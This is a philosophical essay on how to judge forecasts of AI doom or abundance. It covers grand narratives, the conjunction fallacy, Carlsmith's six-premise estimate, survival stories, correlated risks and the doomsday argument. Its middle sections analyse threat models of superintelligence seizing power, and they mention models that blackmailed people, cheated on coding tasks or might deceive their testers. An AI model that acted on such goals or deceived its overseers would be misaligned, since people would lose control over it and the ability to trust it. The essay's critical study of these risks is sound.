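Haddock argues in *Danto's Dialectic* that Danto failed to show that knowledge of future history is impossible. The sentence about 1618 requires knowledge of what happened after 1618, but it doesn't follow that only someone living later could have that knowledge. Danto tries to rule out earlier knowledge by arguing that statements about the future are not yet true, so nobody can know them. Haddock replies that "Argentina will invade the Falkland Islands", said on 10 December 1980, may mean that Argentina invades sometime after that date. On this reading, whether the claim is true doesn't change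 over time, and Danto gives no reason to reject it.

Danto also argues that people can falsify beliefs about what they will do. Haddock thinks a modest version of this argument is sound. Suppose an analyst believes that a company won't release its new model before June, and the company could release it any day. Even if June arrives without a release, the analyst didn't know this would happen, because the belief could easily have been false. But the argument doesn't apply to events that nobody can change, and like Popper's proof it leaves room for probabilities. Haddock advises asking, case by case, what basis a claim could have.

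*What did Danto show?* makes a different criticism, that scientists face the same difficulty as historians. A biologist who sees a population split in two can't tell whether a new species has begun, because that depends on many later generations. Sometimes scientists miss things because they lack a concept, as when Charles Darwin spent hours hunting for fossils in a Welsh valley in 1831 and failed to notice the plain marks that glaciers had left all around him. Scientists know that this happens and carry on investigating, so the paper concludes that Danto's discovery has little practical importance. The biologist can still estimate how often such splits have produced new species. Similarly, nobody today can know that a particular AI model "began" the loss of human control, but people can look for evidence about how likely such a loss is.

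### Lyotard on authority and Berlin on inevitability

Jean-François Lyotard, a French philosopher, was more interested in how people use grand narratives to justify science and institutions. In *The Postmodern Condition* (1979), a report on the state of knowledge for a council of Quebec universities, he defined the postmodern as "incredulity toward metanarratives", his term for these stories. His examples, in the passage reproduced by Tetragrammaton, include the creation of wealth and the Enlightenment story in which "the hero of knowledge" works towards universal peace.

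Lyotard had believed such a story himself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jean François Lyotard* (2018) describes about fifteen years of Marxist activism, which ended when he lost faith in Marxism as a single explanation of history. He thought, for example, that it could not explain why middle-class students joined workers in the French revolt of May 1968. He came to prefer what Literariness' *Key Theories of Jean Francois Lyotard* (2017) calls "little narratives", which are local and don't add up to one account of everything. He still thought people could tell justice from injustice, but only by judging case by case.

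Lyotard's suspicion is easy to apply to AI. If AI is about to end poverty, any delay means more deaths, and the companies building it have a strong claim to electricity, land and lenient rules. If AI is about to kill everyone, the few people who saw it coming have a strong claim to be obeyed. Knowing who gains authority from a forecast is useful, but it doesn't show whether the forecast is true. In a dialogue Lyotard published in 1988, one speaker says that the only serious question facing humanity is that the sun will burn out in 4.5 billion years. That forecast is as sweeping as any, but it rests on the physics of stars and would hold even if every story about progress were wrong.

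The Oxford philosopher Isaiah Berlin had a moral objection to grand theories of history. In "Historical Inevitability", a 1953 lecture published in 1954, he attacked the idea that vast impersonal forces decide what happens. Larsen's *John Plamenatz on 'Historical Inevitability'* summarises his argument. Berlin called these theories "profoundly anti-empirical" because their supporters treat the pattern as given and explain each event by its purpose within that pattern. He added that if nothing could have gone otherwise, nobody is responsible for anything, and praise and blame lose their point. He suspected that this was why people found the theories attractive, and called belief in inevitability "one of the great alibis" for those who would rather not face their responsibility.

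People who build a dangerous machine because they think somebody else would have built it anyway are using inevitability as an alibi. Yudkowsky and Soares are not, because their forecast is conditional on someone building superintelligence, and they want people to choose not to. Berlin's argument therefore applies mainly to forecasts that treat the arrival of superintelligence as settled, whether the forecaster expects paradise or ruin. Even against those forecasts, it shows only that inevitability would be hard to reconcile with ordinary morality, not that it is false.

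In a 1955 letter that Larsen prints, Berlin's colleague John Plamenatz found the diagnosis too simple. He wrote that determinism attracts "the brave and self-reliant" as well as cowards, and that Calvinists, who believed in predestination, had supported freedom more than the Catholic Church had. If both brave people and cowards believe in inevitability, a forecaster's belief in it is poor evidence of her motives and even weaker evidence about the future.

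### AI forecasts as stories

*Predictions Without Futures* (Hong, 2022) argues that predictions about technology are presented as opening up the future but in practice close it off. People come to treat every social problem as something to calculate and control, and stop discussing what kind of society they want. Hong borrows the term "cosmogram" from religious studies for a picture of the whole world that tells people how facts and values fit together. Such a picture can survive any number of failed predictions. *Prediction as a way of foreclosing the future* (2022), a blog post that quotes the article at length, includes two of Hong's examples. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, promised truly intelligent machines by the 1970s, and Elon Musk said that a brain implant could make speech unnecessary within five to ten years. Hong thinks such statements serve to justify what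 people want to do now, whether or not they come true.

Another of Hong's examples is out of date. The article lists cars that can really drive themselves among the promises that always stay in the near future, but driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities. Decades of delay were good evidence against the announced dates, but much weaker evidence that self-driving cars would never arrive. Hong may still be right about why people make these predictions, since a promise that attracts investors can also come true.

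In *Insidious Imaginaries*, the artist and researcher Dejan Grba (2025) objects more broadly that nobody has a definition of intelligence precise enough to measure progress towards superintelligence. He adds a version of Popper's objection about unique processes, that forecasters have no precedents to calibrate against. He concludes that most such speculation therefore has no legitimate role in policy. That conclusion is too strong, because if the lack of precedents disqualified forecasts of catastrophe, it would also disqualify the forecast that superintelligence would be harmless, and governments would still have to decide what to do.

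Grba also borrows a test from another writer. In many stories about superintelligence, he says, a reader can replace the word with "magic", "miracle" or "deity" without changing the meaning. The test is more useful than Grba's general verdict because some claims pass it. "Superintelligence will solve all our problems" fails, since it reads equally well with "a deity". But "A superintelligence trained by today's methods may pursue goals its developers didn't intend" passes, because it attributes the problem to training methods, which people can investigate and which have no equivalent for a deity.

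The comparison with religion has a longer history. In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008) found three features of early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing in popular books about robotics and AI: alienation from the present world, longing for a heavenly new one, and purified bodies to live in there. Geraci told Broadband Breakfast's *AI Apocalypse?* that the writers "slide out God" and put scientific laws in his place. His list fits the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects people to merge with machines, far better than it fits Yudkowsky and Soares, whose forecast ends with everyone dead and no new world.

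Lagerkvist, Scheuer and Coeckelbergh (2026), in *Prophetic memory*, compare today's AI leaders with the Hebrew prophets, who offered warnings and hope to people suffering war and exile. They cite a 2017 post in which Altman called restoring optimism about the future a duty and said the only way he knew to do it was to create abundance through technology. They grant that none of these speakers refers openly to the prophetic tradition, but argue that the pattern works unnoticed. This makes their claim hard to test, since a speaker who never mentions scripture supports it about as well as one who does.

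Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) recalls a 2016 talk in which the programmer Maciej Cegłowski called fear of superintelligence "Religion 2.0" and likened it to string theory, as something "completely inaccessible to experiment". The charge that it can't be tested was fairer then than it is today, when researchers can look for unintended goals in existing models.

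Just Tech's *The AI Apocalypse* mentions a list of dates on which people expected the world to end. All the dates that have passed were wrong, as they had to be for anyone to be alive to read the list. These failures are a good reason to distrust anyone who works out the date from scripture, but they are much weaker evidence against a forecast derived from the behaviour of machines.

### Why a detailed story feels likely

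Adding detail to a forecast can never make it more probable. For any two events *A* and *B*, the probability that both happen is at most the probability that *A* happens, because every case in which both happen is also a case of *A*. This is the conjunction rule, and people often break it. In a 1983 paper, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described Linda, an outspoken young woman who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. They asked 142 students whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the second answer, even though it can't be more probable than the first.

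Critics have replied that the students may have taken "bank teller" to mean one who wasn't a feminist. Another experiment in the same paper avoids this problem. In July 1982 Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would then suspend relations. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. People judged the longer forecast more than three times as likely, presumably because the invasion supplied a reason for the break.

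The result also suggests that some of the first group never thought of Poland. A scenario can therefore correct an estimate as well as inflate one. If someone raises her estimate of catastrophe from 5% to 8% after reading a story about a stolen AI model, she may have overlooked theft before. But if she now thinks that theft and catastrophe together are more likely than catastrophe by any route, she has made a mistake.

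*Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a critique of Yudkowsky and Soares, objects that one of their book's three parts consists entirely of a story about an AI named Sable. A story that long has practically no chance of coming true in every detail, but this doesn't refute the forecast, which covers every route to the same ending. Still, a reader who finishes the story more convinced of the forecast should be able to name the fact or mechanism that convinced her.

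Counting cases helps people avoid this mistake. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's problems, about heart attacks, 65% of people broke the rule when asked for percentages, but only 25% did when asked how many of 100 men fitted each description. A forecaster can likewise imagine 100 futures in which somebody builds a superintelligence and estimate how many of them involve people losing control. The futures in which people lose control in one particular way are among those, so there can't be more of them.

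### What the suspicion cannot show

Where a belief comes from doesn't show that it is false. The chemist August Kekulé said he got the idea of benzene's ring structure from a daydream about a snake seizing its own tail, but chemists accept the ring because of how benzene behaves. Grba mentions that Sam Bankman-Fried, a prominent supporter of the effective altruism movement, went to prison for fraud. His fraud may be a reason to audit the movement's donors, but it has no bearing on whether engineers can control a superintelligence.

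The origin of a belief does matter when the belief itself is offered as evidence. If a hundred researchers fear AI because they all read the same novels at fifteen, their agreement is little better evidence than one researcher's opinion, though this doesn't make their arguments any weaker.

Distrusting all grand narratives also involves a sweeping claim. According to Literariness, Lyotard held that the search for knowledge itself destroys grand narratives, which gives the history of knowledge a direction and something like an ending. The Marxist writer Isaac Deutscher, reviewing Berlin, complained that Berlin protested against other people's generalisations on almost every page and then condemned nearly all the great philosophers at once. Deutscher feared that only Popper and Berlin himself were spared. Haddock similarly calls Danto "almost as immodest" as the philosophy he attacked. None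 of this shows that any particular forecast of doom or abundance is right, but a critic still has to examine the forecast itself and can't dismiss it as one of a type.

"Things will go on much as before" is also a story, in which people panic about a new machine, then adjust, and life returns to normal, as the narrator expected. "Normal technology" is a description of Danto's kind, because whether it fits AI depends on what AI does over the coming decades. "Bubble" is another, since a boom counts as a bubble only if it later bursts. Narayanan and Kapoor do have evidence about how slowly organisations adopt new tools, and readers can judge that evidence without accepting the story.

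### Removing the plot

To test a forecast, a reader can remove the plot and see which causal claims still have evidence of their own. An invented but typical passage might read: "Intelligence made humans the masters of the Earth. Now they are building their successor, their last invention, and it will do to them what they did to the other animals." The reader would cut "successor" and "last" because they assume the ending. The reader would also cut the symmetry between people and animals, which makes the ending feel deserved but doesn't cause anything.

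Three causal claims remain. The first is that a much more intelligent agent can overpower a less intelligent one. The history of species offers some support for this, although people have fought rats for thousands of years without getting rid of them. The second is that machines built by present methods would act against human interests. Experiments with existing models provide partial evidence on this. The third is that people would fail to notice or stop the machines in time, and the relevant evidence is how companies and governments have handled earlier warnings. If a reader is less confident after considering the claims this way, the confidence she lost came from the plot.

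Without the story of progress freeing humanity from toil, the abundance forecast makes two claims. The first is that machine labour makes goods cheaper, and there is plenty of evidence for that from earlier machines. The second is that everyone will share in the gains, which depends on politics, as Khosla said. Without its reassuring tone, the continuity forecast claims that businesses take a long time to reorganise around a new technology, as factories did with electricity. There is good historical evidence for that. But the forecast also assumes that AI will do little to speed up its own adoption, and electricity is poor evidence for that because an electric motor could not advise a factory owner on how to rearrange the factory.

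## Testing the general theory behind the forecast

Once a reader sets aside a forecast's story, the causal claims that remain usually depend on a general theory, such as one about what intelligent machines will want or how fast technology improves. A well-tested theory can justify a confident forecast of an outcome even if nobody can foresee the events that lead to it. Forecasters defend some of their boldest predictions about AI this way.

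### Predicting the end without the path

Yudkowsky and Soares say they don't know when superintelligence will arrive or how it would kill people. They separate "hard calls", such as dates and methods, from "easy calls", which careful people can make with enough background knowledge. *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, by Quirk, quotes two of their illustrations: someone who buys one lottery ticket can safely expect to lose without knowing which numbers will be drawn, and an ice cube dropped into hot water will melt even though nobody can track every molecule. Elsewhere their book uses a chess example, with the program Stockfish in place of the grandmaster who is sure to beat a beginner. They write that "Pathways are harder to predict than endpoints" in a passage reproduced by *Book Review*, a long review on the site GreaterWrong.

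*Resources for Part II* of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* accordingly says that the book's story about Sable isn't a prediction. In an interview with the Carnegie Endowment, Soares applied the distinction between easy and hard predictions to timing, saying that dangerous systems might arrive within the year or take ten years, but that their eventual arrival is much easier to predict. The book's website extends the method to the whole universe, saying it is an "easier call" that somebody, human or not, will eventually put most matter to some purpose.

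Each of the everyday examples has a different kind of support, and all of them have more than the forecast about superintelligence.

The ice cube melts because the whole glass is liquid in nearly all the ways the molecules could share the available energy. Physicists can count these arrangements, and they have tested the theory behind the counting for over a century. They can calculate that cooling 250 grams of water from 80°C to freezing point releases about 84 kilojoules, while melting a 20-gram cube takes only about 7. They can also use the theory to work out when the forecast would fail. Melting a kilogram of ice would take about 334 kilojoules, so about three quarters of it would still be frozen when the water reached freezing point.

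The lottery forecast relies on known rules. If players choose six numbers out of 49, there are 13,983,816 possible combinations, and the organisers take care to make them equally likely.

The chess forecast relies mostly on a record of games. Under the standard rating formula, a player rated 800 points above an opponent can expect to score about 99%, and players can check the formula against actual results. The forecast also relies on the rules of chess, which give two opposing players equal forces and clearly define winning. If Stockfish had to start with a king and two pawns against a full set of pieces, an ordinary club player would beat it.

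There is no such record for superintelligence, and Normal Tech's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that past extinctions and industrial revolutions can't substitute for one. It is also impossible to count the goals an AI might have the way physicists count arrangements of molecules. Even if most conceivable goals would be deadly, a trained AI's goals might not be, because training doesn't pick goals at random. Similarly, most printed books make sense even though most conceivable sequences of letters are gibberish, because writers don't choose letters at random. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore need, and offer, a theory of what training does.

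### The premises about goals and power

Yudkowsky and Soares's theory starts from how companies make AI. Engineers begin with hundreds of billions of numbers, called weights, and repeatedly adjust each one to make the system's output a little more accurate, using a procedure called gradient descent. They don't write the rules by which the system thinks. Yudkowsky and Soares say that engineers grow AI rather than craft it, so nobody knows in detail why a finished system does what it does.

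Next, they argue that training a system to succeed at hard tasks also trains it to pursue goals persistently, because persistence helps it succeed. They call this "wanting", and say Stockfish wants to win in this sense, whether or not it feels anything. However, they don't think a system will want what its trainers intended. Evolution selected human ancestors for leaving descendants, but it produced people who love ice cream and use birth control. They conclude that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own".

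Whatever the AI wanted, keeping humans alive would almost never be the most efficient way to get it, since humans use resources and might build a rival superintelligence. In any conflict, the AI would win by means that people hadn't thought possible, just as the Aztecs hadn't thought guns possible before they faced them. Finally, engineers can only test their safety methods on systems too weak to kill everyone, so the methods have to work the first time a system is strong enough to do so.

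The conclusion needs all of these premises, and critics accept some more readily than others. Quirk agrees that machines will greatly surpass people and that a superintelligence could defeat humanity, but is less persuaded that it would choose to. Quirk also objects that the comparison with physics implies almost as much confidence as we have in a natural law. The GreaterWrong *Book Review* is sympathetic to the whole argument but would still add "probably" before "dies". Yudkowsky and Soares give an example of an easy call that failed. Anyone would have expected Vesna Vulović, a flight attendant, to die when her plane broke up in the air in 1972, but she survived.

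The premise that strange goals lead to extermination has drawn particular criticism. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, complains that the book doesn't fully explain its premises, and Transformer's *Book Review* identifies this one as a gap. It points out that humans keep monkeys around even though eliminating them might serve human aims better. But people have also wiped out many species unintentionally by using their land. The fact that an AI's goals differ from ours doesn't determine how much of the world it would want to use or whether it would care about people. Human survival would depend on both, and even slight concern for people might be enough if sparing them took few resources.

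In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu dispute the comparison between AI training and evolution. All three work at the AI company Mechanize, so they have a commercial interest in the answer, but their argument doesn't depend on it. Natural selection can change behaviour only through genes, which contain none of what an animal learns during its life. Gradient descent adjusts every weight directly, which makes it more like a brain learning. They argue that people do get what they train for, in the sense that children raised to think it immoral to charge interest on loans reliably come to think so. This weakens the comparison with evolution considerably, but it doesn't show that training works well enough, since children also learn to hide what their parents disapprove of.

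Yudkowsky and Soares cite models that blackmailed people, cheated on coding tasks or praised Hitler as signs of alien drives. Barnett and his co-authors reply that these are recognisably human vices. They may be right, but one of their readers noted in the comments that a superintelligent human with selfish goals would be dangerous too. The forecast of doom requires AI goals that conflict with human survival, and human-like goals can also conflict with it.

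The most serious charge from Barnett and his co-authors is that no observation could count against the theory. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute a chatbot's bad behavior to alien drives, and its good behavior to its makers having trained it to seem nice. Barnett and his co-authors compare this to suspecting that a colleague who brings in homemade cookies plans to poison the office. The comparison is a little unfair, because people have long experience of colleagues, and the colleague was not trained to seem generous. But the charge still needs an answer, because a theory about current training methods should predict something about the systems those methods have already produced.

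One such prediction is that if training mostly gives models unintended goals, conflicts between what a model pursues and what its developers intended should become more common or more serious as models gain new abilities. If developers can instead fix problems as they appear, these conflicts should become rarer. Testers would need methods that don't rely on the model's own account of itself, since a more capable model would also be better at deception.

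Barnett and his co-authors think developers will have time for such repairs. They expect AI to pass through stages at which it can resist control in some situations but not in others, rather than jump straight from weak to unstoppable. They compare this middle ground to Microsoft, which nobody can easily shut down but which can't take over the world. This is plausible if AI improves gradually, but mistakes at those stages help only if developers notice them and correct the cause before building the next system.

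*Yudkowsky and Soares' Book Is Empty* objects to the comparison with chess because success in chess or protein structure prediction, where the data and goals are clear, may not carry over to scientific discovery, where they often aren't. This objection has weakened for mathematics, since AI systems now prove new theorems. But unlike a proof, which a computer can check, a plan for defeating the world's governments can't be checked without trying it.

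### Universal theories of progress

Optimists use general theories too. The best known is Ray Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns", set out in a 2001 essay of that name. He argued that progress speeds up exponentially because each generation of technology supplies better tools for making the next. He expected the twenty-first century to bring roughly 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate of the year 2000.

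Kurzweil's best evidence is that the cost of computation fell roughly exponentially through the twentieth century, as engineers moved from mechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. This is good evidence about computers, but Kurzweil extends the law to progress in general, which has no unit of measurement. One of his charts plots the gaps between major events, from the origin of life to the personal computer, and the gaps get steadily shorter. But people who list milestones remember more of the recent ones, so a scholar in 1700 could have drawn a similar chart that accelerated towards 1700.

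Other technologies have not followed the law. Airliners, for example, cruise no faster today than in 1960. Kurzweil accepts that each technology eventually levels off, but he expects a new one to take over, as transistors took over from vacuum tubes. A handful of past replacements makes another one likely but doesn't guarantee it, so in Popper's terms Kurzweil's law is only a partly explained trend.

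David Deutsch's more philosophical theory is that people can achieve anything the laws of physics allow if they have the right knowledge. He reasons that if a change were impossible no matter what people knew, that impossibility would be a regularity in nature, and therefore a law of physics forbidding the change. He concludes that problems are solvable. For AI, this would mean that a way to control superintelligence exists unless the laws of physics rule it out.

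Even if Deutsch's principle is right, it doesn't guarantee that people will find solutions in time, and Deutsch doesn't claim that it does. Nothing in physics prevented doctors from vaccinating the Aztecs when smallpox reached Mexico in 1520, but nobody developed a vaccine until 1796. Yudkowsky and Soares could accept the principle, because they say only that controlling superintelligence is far beyond humanity's *current* knowledge and skill. They disagree with the optimists about whether people would survive their mistakes and be able to learn from them.

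Yudkowsky and Soares also consider it a relatively easy call that if something looks possible under the laws of physics, somebody will eventually do it. Flight and nuclear weapons fit this rule, but people remember those cases because somebody did them. Engineers in the 1950s and 1960s designed spaceships propelled by nuclear explosions, and nobody has built one. The rule sets no deadline, so its supporters can always answer "not yet" and nobody can prove them wrong. The rule is more convincing for superintelligence than for most possible inventions because companies are spending heavily to build it, but that spending is not evidence about inventions in general.

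Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast of slow adoption relies on a more modest generalisation. Several separate cases support this generalisation, which is an advantage over any theory of history as a whole, but AI that sped up its own adoption would be an exception.

### Carlsmith's six premises

A forecaster can also break a theory into steps and estimate each one. In 2021 Joe Carlsmith, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, did this for existential catastrophe from AI systems that seek power, with a deadline of 2070. He divided the argument into six premises and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true:

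1. It becomes possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that make and carry out plans: 65%.
2. People have strong incentives to build them: 80%.
3. It is much harder to build systems that behave as intended than to build faulty ones that people still want to use: 40%.
4. Some of the faulty systems seek power over people in ways that do great damage: 65%.
5. The problem grows until humanity has lost almost all its power: 40%.
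6. That loss is an existential catastrophe: 95%.

Because each figure assumes the earlier premises, he could multiply them:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

Multiplying the premises' probabilities gives about 5%. The running product is 52% after two premises, 21% after three and 14% after four. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%. Raising only the third and fifth premises from 40% to 60% would be enough for a change of that size, bringing the result to nearly 12%.

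Some readers thought 5% was far too low. One commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, the forum post that presented Carlsmith's work, pointed out that 5% means being about 95% confident that no such disaster will happen by 2070, which seemed to them "an awful lot of confidence". The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't show that the confidence is misplaced, because there are many specific disasters that people can reasonably be more than 95% confident won't happen.

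A better objection is that the method commits what Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast that Donald Trump had about a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump had to get through and gave him even odds at each, which works out to about a 1.6% chance of passing all six. Trump won the nomination, which doesn't by itself refute a 2% forecast, but the calculation had a fault that was visible in advance. If Trump survived the first few stages, that would suggest he was a stronger candidate than Silver thought, so his odds at the later stages should have been better than even.

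People can make the same mistake with AI. Someone judging the fifth premise has to assume that companies have already deployed systems that seek power and do great damage. Developers' safety methods would then have already failed, which is a reason to be less confident that people will regain control. Forecasters who forget this will put the later probabilities too low. They may also avoid figures like 98% out of modesty, and multiplying many lower figures always gives a small result.

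Long chains of premises also leave things out. The Alignment Newsletter describes Carlsmith's 5% as a lower bound, since catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* mentions Soares's view that it might be more natural to think of the risk as having many alternative causes. The reviewer objects that Carlsmith asks how people might avoid a catastrophe, when they need to reach a state in which one is extremely unlikely.

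Carlsmith accepted that his method raised such questions, but he replied in the comments on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* that refusing to split a claim can hide how many separate things have to be true. He also added an appendix that restates the argument with fewer premises and in both positive and negative forms. This is a sensible check, because a forecaster's estimate isn't yet stable if it changes a lot when she rewords the same argument.

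### Four ways to survive

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) identify four main ways humanity could survive. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. In a technical plateau, AI never becomes extremely powerful because the science is too hard. In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research. With alignment, extremely powerful systems exist but their goals keep them from destroying humanity. With oversight, some systems have destructive goals, but people reliably detect and disable them.

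To get a probability of destruction, they multiply together the chances that each possibility fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. Someone who gives each of the four possibilities a 10% chance of success gets 0.9⁴, or about 66%. A 50% chance for each gives 6.25%, and a 90% chance gives 0.01%. The first and last estimates of success differ by a factor of nine, but the resulting probabilities of destruction differ by a factor of more than 6,500.

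They argue that nobody can estimate a very low risk without being quite confident about particular routes to survival. Suppose someone gives the two plateaus together an 80% chance. To estimate the overall risk at 5% or less, that person must also think alignment or oversight has at least a 75% chance of working if both plateaus fail, because 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05. Each route also has its own difficulty. For example, a ban would need agreement from countries and companies that all stand to gain from breaking it.

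Hawthorne and his co-authors are pessimistic partly because they consider survival over a few thousand years, and over so long a time even a tiny annual risk adds up. If oversight had an independent 0.1% chance of failing disastrously each year, the chance of at least one such failure would be about 3% over 30 years and 95% over 3,000. As with Bostrom's cycle of collapse and recovery, the result would be different if the annual risk shrank fast enough.

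Leonard Dung, a philosopher at Ruhr University Bochum, welcomes the approach but says it has the opposite weakness to Carlsmith's. A list of ways to survive can be incomplete, which makes the risk look too high. Dung's example is a world with many superintelligent systems, some with bad goals, in which none can take over because the others would stop it. Adding a fifth category for "everything else" doesn't help much, because nobody can estimate the probability of scenarios they haven't thought of.

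Dung therefore suggests using both methods. Arguments that list the steps to catastrophe give a lower bound on the risk, and arguments that list the ways to survive give an upper bound. If a forecaster's lower bound is 30% and her upper bound is 10%, at least one of her estimates must be wrong. But these are bounds only if her figures for the listed scenarios are about right, and they can be compared only if they concern the same event. Carlsmith's 5% covers the years to 2070. Cappelen and his co-authors cover millennia and count a drastic loss of human autonomy as destruction, so their 66% and Carlsmith's 5% are not the two ends of one range.

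### Independent and correlated steps

In a third form, survival is the hard part. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, sort the ways AI could lead to the death of all or almost all humans into five types: killing intended by states, by other institutions, by individuals or by AI itself, and killing that nobody intends. They observe that humanity must prevent all five to survive. This is true by definition, and they present all five as avoidable. But putting numbers into this form may give an alarming answer. If each type had an independent 10% chance, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%.

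A forecaster who has little idea about any single step might give each one a 50% chance. If catastrophe requires six steps to all happen, her estimate of the risk is 1.6%. If it requires four protections to all fail, her estimate is 6.3%. If any one of five dangers is enough to cause it, her estimate is 97%. She is equally ignorant in each case, so these differences come from the structure of the argument.

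These figures are also right only if the steps are independent, which they probably aren't. Suppose she thinks AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control. If it is hard, each bad step has a 90% chance of happening, and if it is easy, each has a 10% chance. Any single step still has a 50% chance overall. But once one bad step has happened, she should be 90% sure that AI is hard to control, so the chance of the next one rises to 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). The chance that all four happen is the average of 0.9⁴ and 0.1⁴, which is about 33%.

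| What catastrophe requires | Independent steps, 50% each | Correlated steps, 50% each on average |
|---|---|---|
| All six steps happen | 1.6% | 26.6% |
| All four protections fail | 6.3% | 32.8% |
| At least one of five dangers happens | 96.9% | 70.5% |

Correlation raises the risk when catastrophe needs every step and lowers it when any one step is enough. In the second case, the five dangers tend to occur together or not at all, which leaves more worlds with none of them. Grossi (2025) argues in *What are the odds?* that even someone with no view about any of the four survival stories should put the risk higher than they might first think, because of how the stories are related.

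Cappelen and his co-authors can handle correlation in principle, since they ask for each probability on the assumption that the earlier protections failed. Carlsmith likewise conditions each premise on the earlier ones. But people have to make this adjustment in their heads, and someone who answers "about 50%" four times in a row probably hasn't made it.

The average can also mislead. In this example, the forecaster's overall probability is 33%, but she thinks the risk is either about 66% or close to zero. Evidence about which of the two is right would help her far more than a more careful estimate of any one step.

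### The doomsday argument

The doomsday argument is a theory that predicts an early end for humanity using only a person's place in the order of human births, without any evidence about AI, war or disease. The astrophysicist Brandon Carter devised it in the early 1980s, and John Leslie later became one of its main defenders.

Roughly 100 billion people have been born so far. Suppose the total number who will ever live is either 200 billion or 200 trillion, and someone thinks these equally likely before considering her birth rank. Under the argument, she should reason as if she were picked at random from all the humans who will ever live, so that every rank is equally likely. Her chance of having her particular rank, about 100 billion, is then one in 200 billion under the smaller total and one in 200 trillion under the larger. The first chance is 1,000 times the second. Bayes' rule multiplies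 her prior odds of 1 to 1 by this ratio, giving odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of the smaller total, or a probability of about 99.9%.

Even if she starts with a strong belief in a long future and gives the smaller total only a 1% probability, she ends up giving it about 91%. But "doom soon" could still mean centuries from now, because at about 130 million births a year, another 100 billion people would take nearly 800 years to be born.

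The reasoning works for urns. One urn holds balls numbered 1 to 10, and another holds balls numbered 1 to 10,000. If someone chooses an urn by coin toss and draws number 7, the ball almost certainly came from the urn with 10 balls. Defenders add that if everyone in history had predicted that the total number of people ever to live would be less than 20 times their own birth rank, 95% of them would have been right. Critics reply that nobody was picked at random from all the people who ever live, and that someone alive today could not have been a Roman or a citizen of the year 5000.

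Another reply accepts the random pick but adds a step. The physicist and philosopher Dennis Dieks proposed it in 1992, and Bostrom later named it the self-indication assumption. It holds that a person's own existence is evidence that many people exist, because a larger population offers more chances to be somebody. She should therefore weight each total by the number of people in it before she considers her rank. The larger total has 1,000 times as many people, so her odds start at 1,000 to 1 in its favour. Her birth rank then favours the smaller total by 1,000 to 1, and the two shifts cancel exactly:

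(1 : 1) × (1 : 1,000) × (1,000 : 1) = 1 : 1

She is back where she started, and her birth rank has told her nothing about humanity's future.

The self-indication assumption also has an awkward consequence. Bostrom imagines physicists who have narrowed the possibilities to two theories, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers in the universe as the other. They plan an experiment to decide between them, but a philosopher tells them it is unnecessary because, under the assumption, the theory with more observers is already a trillion times more likely. Most people find this absurd, but philosophers haven't agreed on a way to avoid it that still blocks the doomsday argument.

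The reference-class objection applies to the random pick, because someone who reasons as if she were a random human has to decide who counts as one. She could include Neanderthals, as well as any conscious machines or altered descendants that come later. She could also restrict the class to people who have heard of the doomsday argument, which would put her very near the beginning of that class. Each choice gives her a different rank and a different forecast, and the argument provides no basis for deciding which is correct.

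The choice of reference class also changes what "doom" would mean. If the class includes only biological humans, it could end because everyone died, or because people gradually turned themselves into something else and flourished. The doomsday argument supports both endings equally. To tell them apart, a forecaster would need evidence about what causes each one, which a birth rank can't provide.

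## Checking the record of long-range forecasts

General theories leave room for very different forecasts, so it is useful to check how accurate past forecasts were when they looked decades ahead. Until recently, hardly anyone knew. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, has tested political forecasters since the 1980s. Muehlhauser quotes him as saying there was no evidence that they could predict anything ten years out "beyond the excruciatingly obvious". Some of Tetlock's own old data now suggest that this claim was too strong.

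### Forecasts made in 1988 and 1997

Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, scored forecasts that Tetlock collected from 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. The 25-year forecasts from 1997 came due in 2022. Each person estimated how likely each of about twenty countries was to declare itself a nuclear power and carry out at least one test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether borders would move or regions would break away. Four people in the 1988 group and eleven in the 1997 group counted as experts on nuclear weapons because they worked or wrote on the subject, and nine in the 1997 group counted as experts on borders. The others were well-educated generalists.

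The researchers looked for topics where change is slow but does sometimes happen. India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers during the period. Nine of the 40 border changes they asked about happened within 25 years, including the secession in Sudan and the change to the border between Russia and Ukraine.

The experts had an average Brier score of 0.034 on nuclear weapons and the non-experts 0.057, so expertise clearly helped. On borders, the experts scored 0.097 and the non-experts 0.092, a difference too small to be meaningful. Error grew by about 0.005 for each extra year ahead on borders, 2.5 times the rate of 0.002 on nuclear weapons.

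| Brier score (lower is better) | Experts | Non-experts | Always giving the base rate | Always predicting no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
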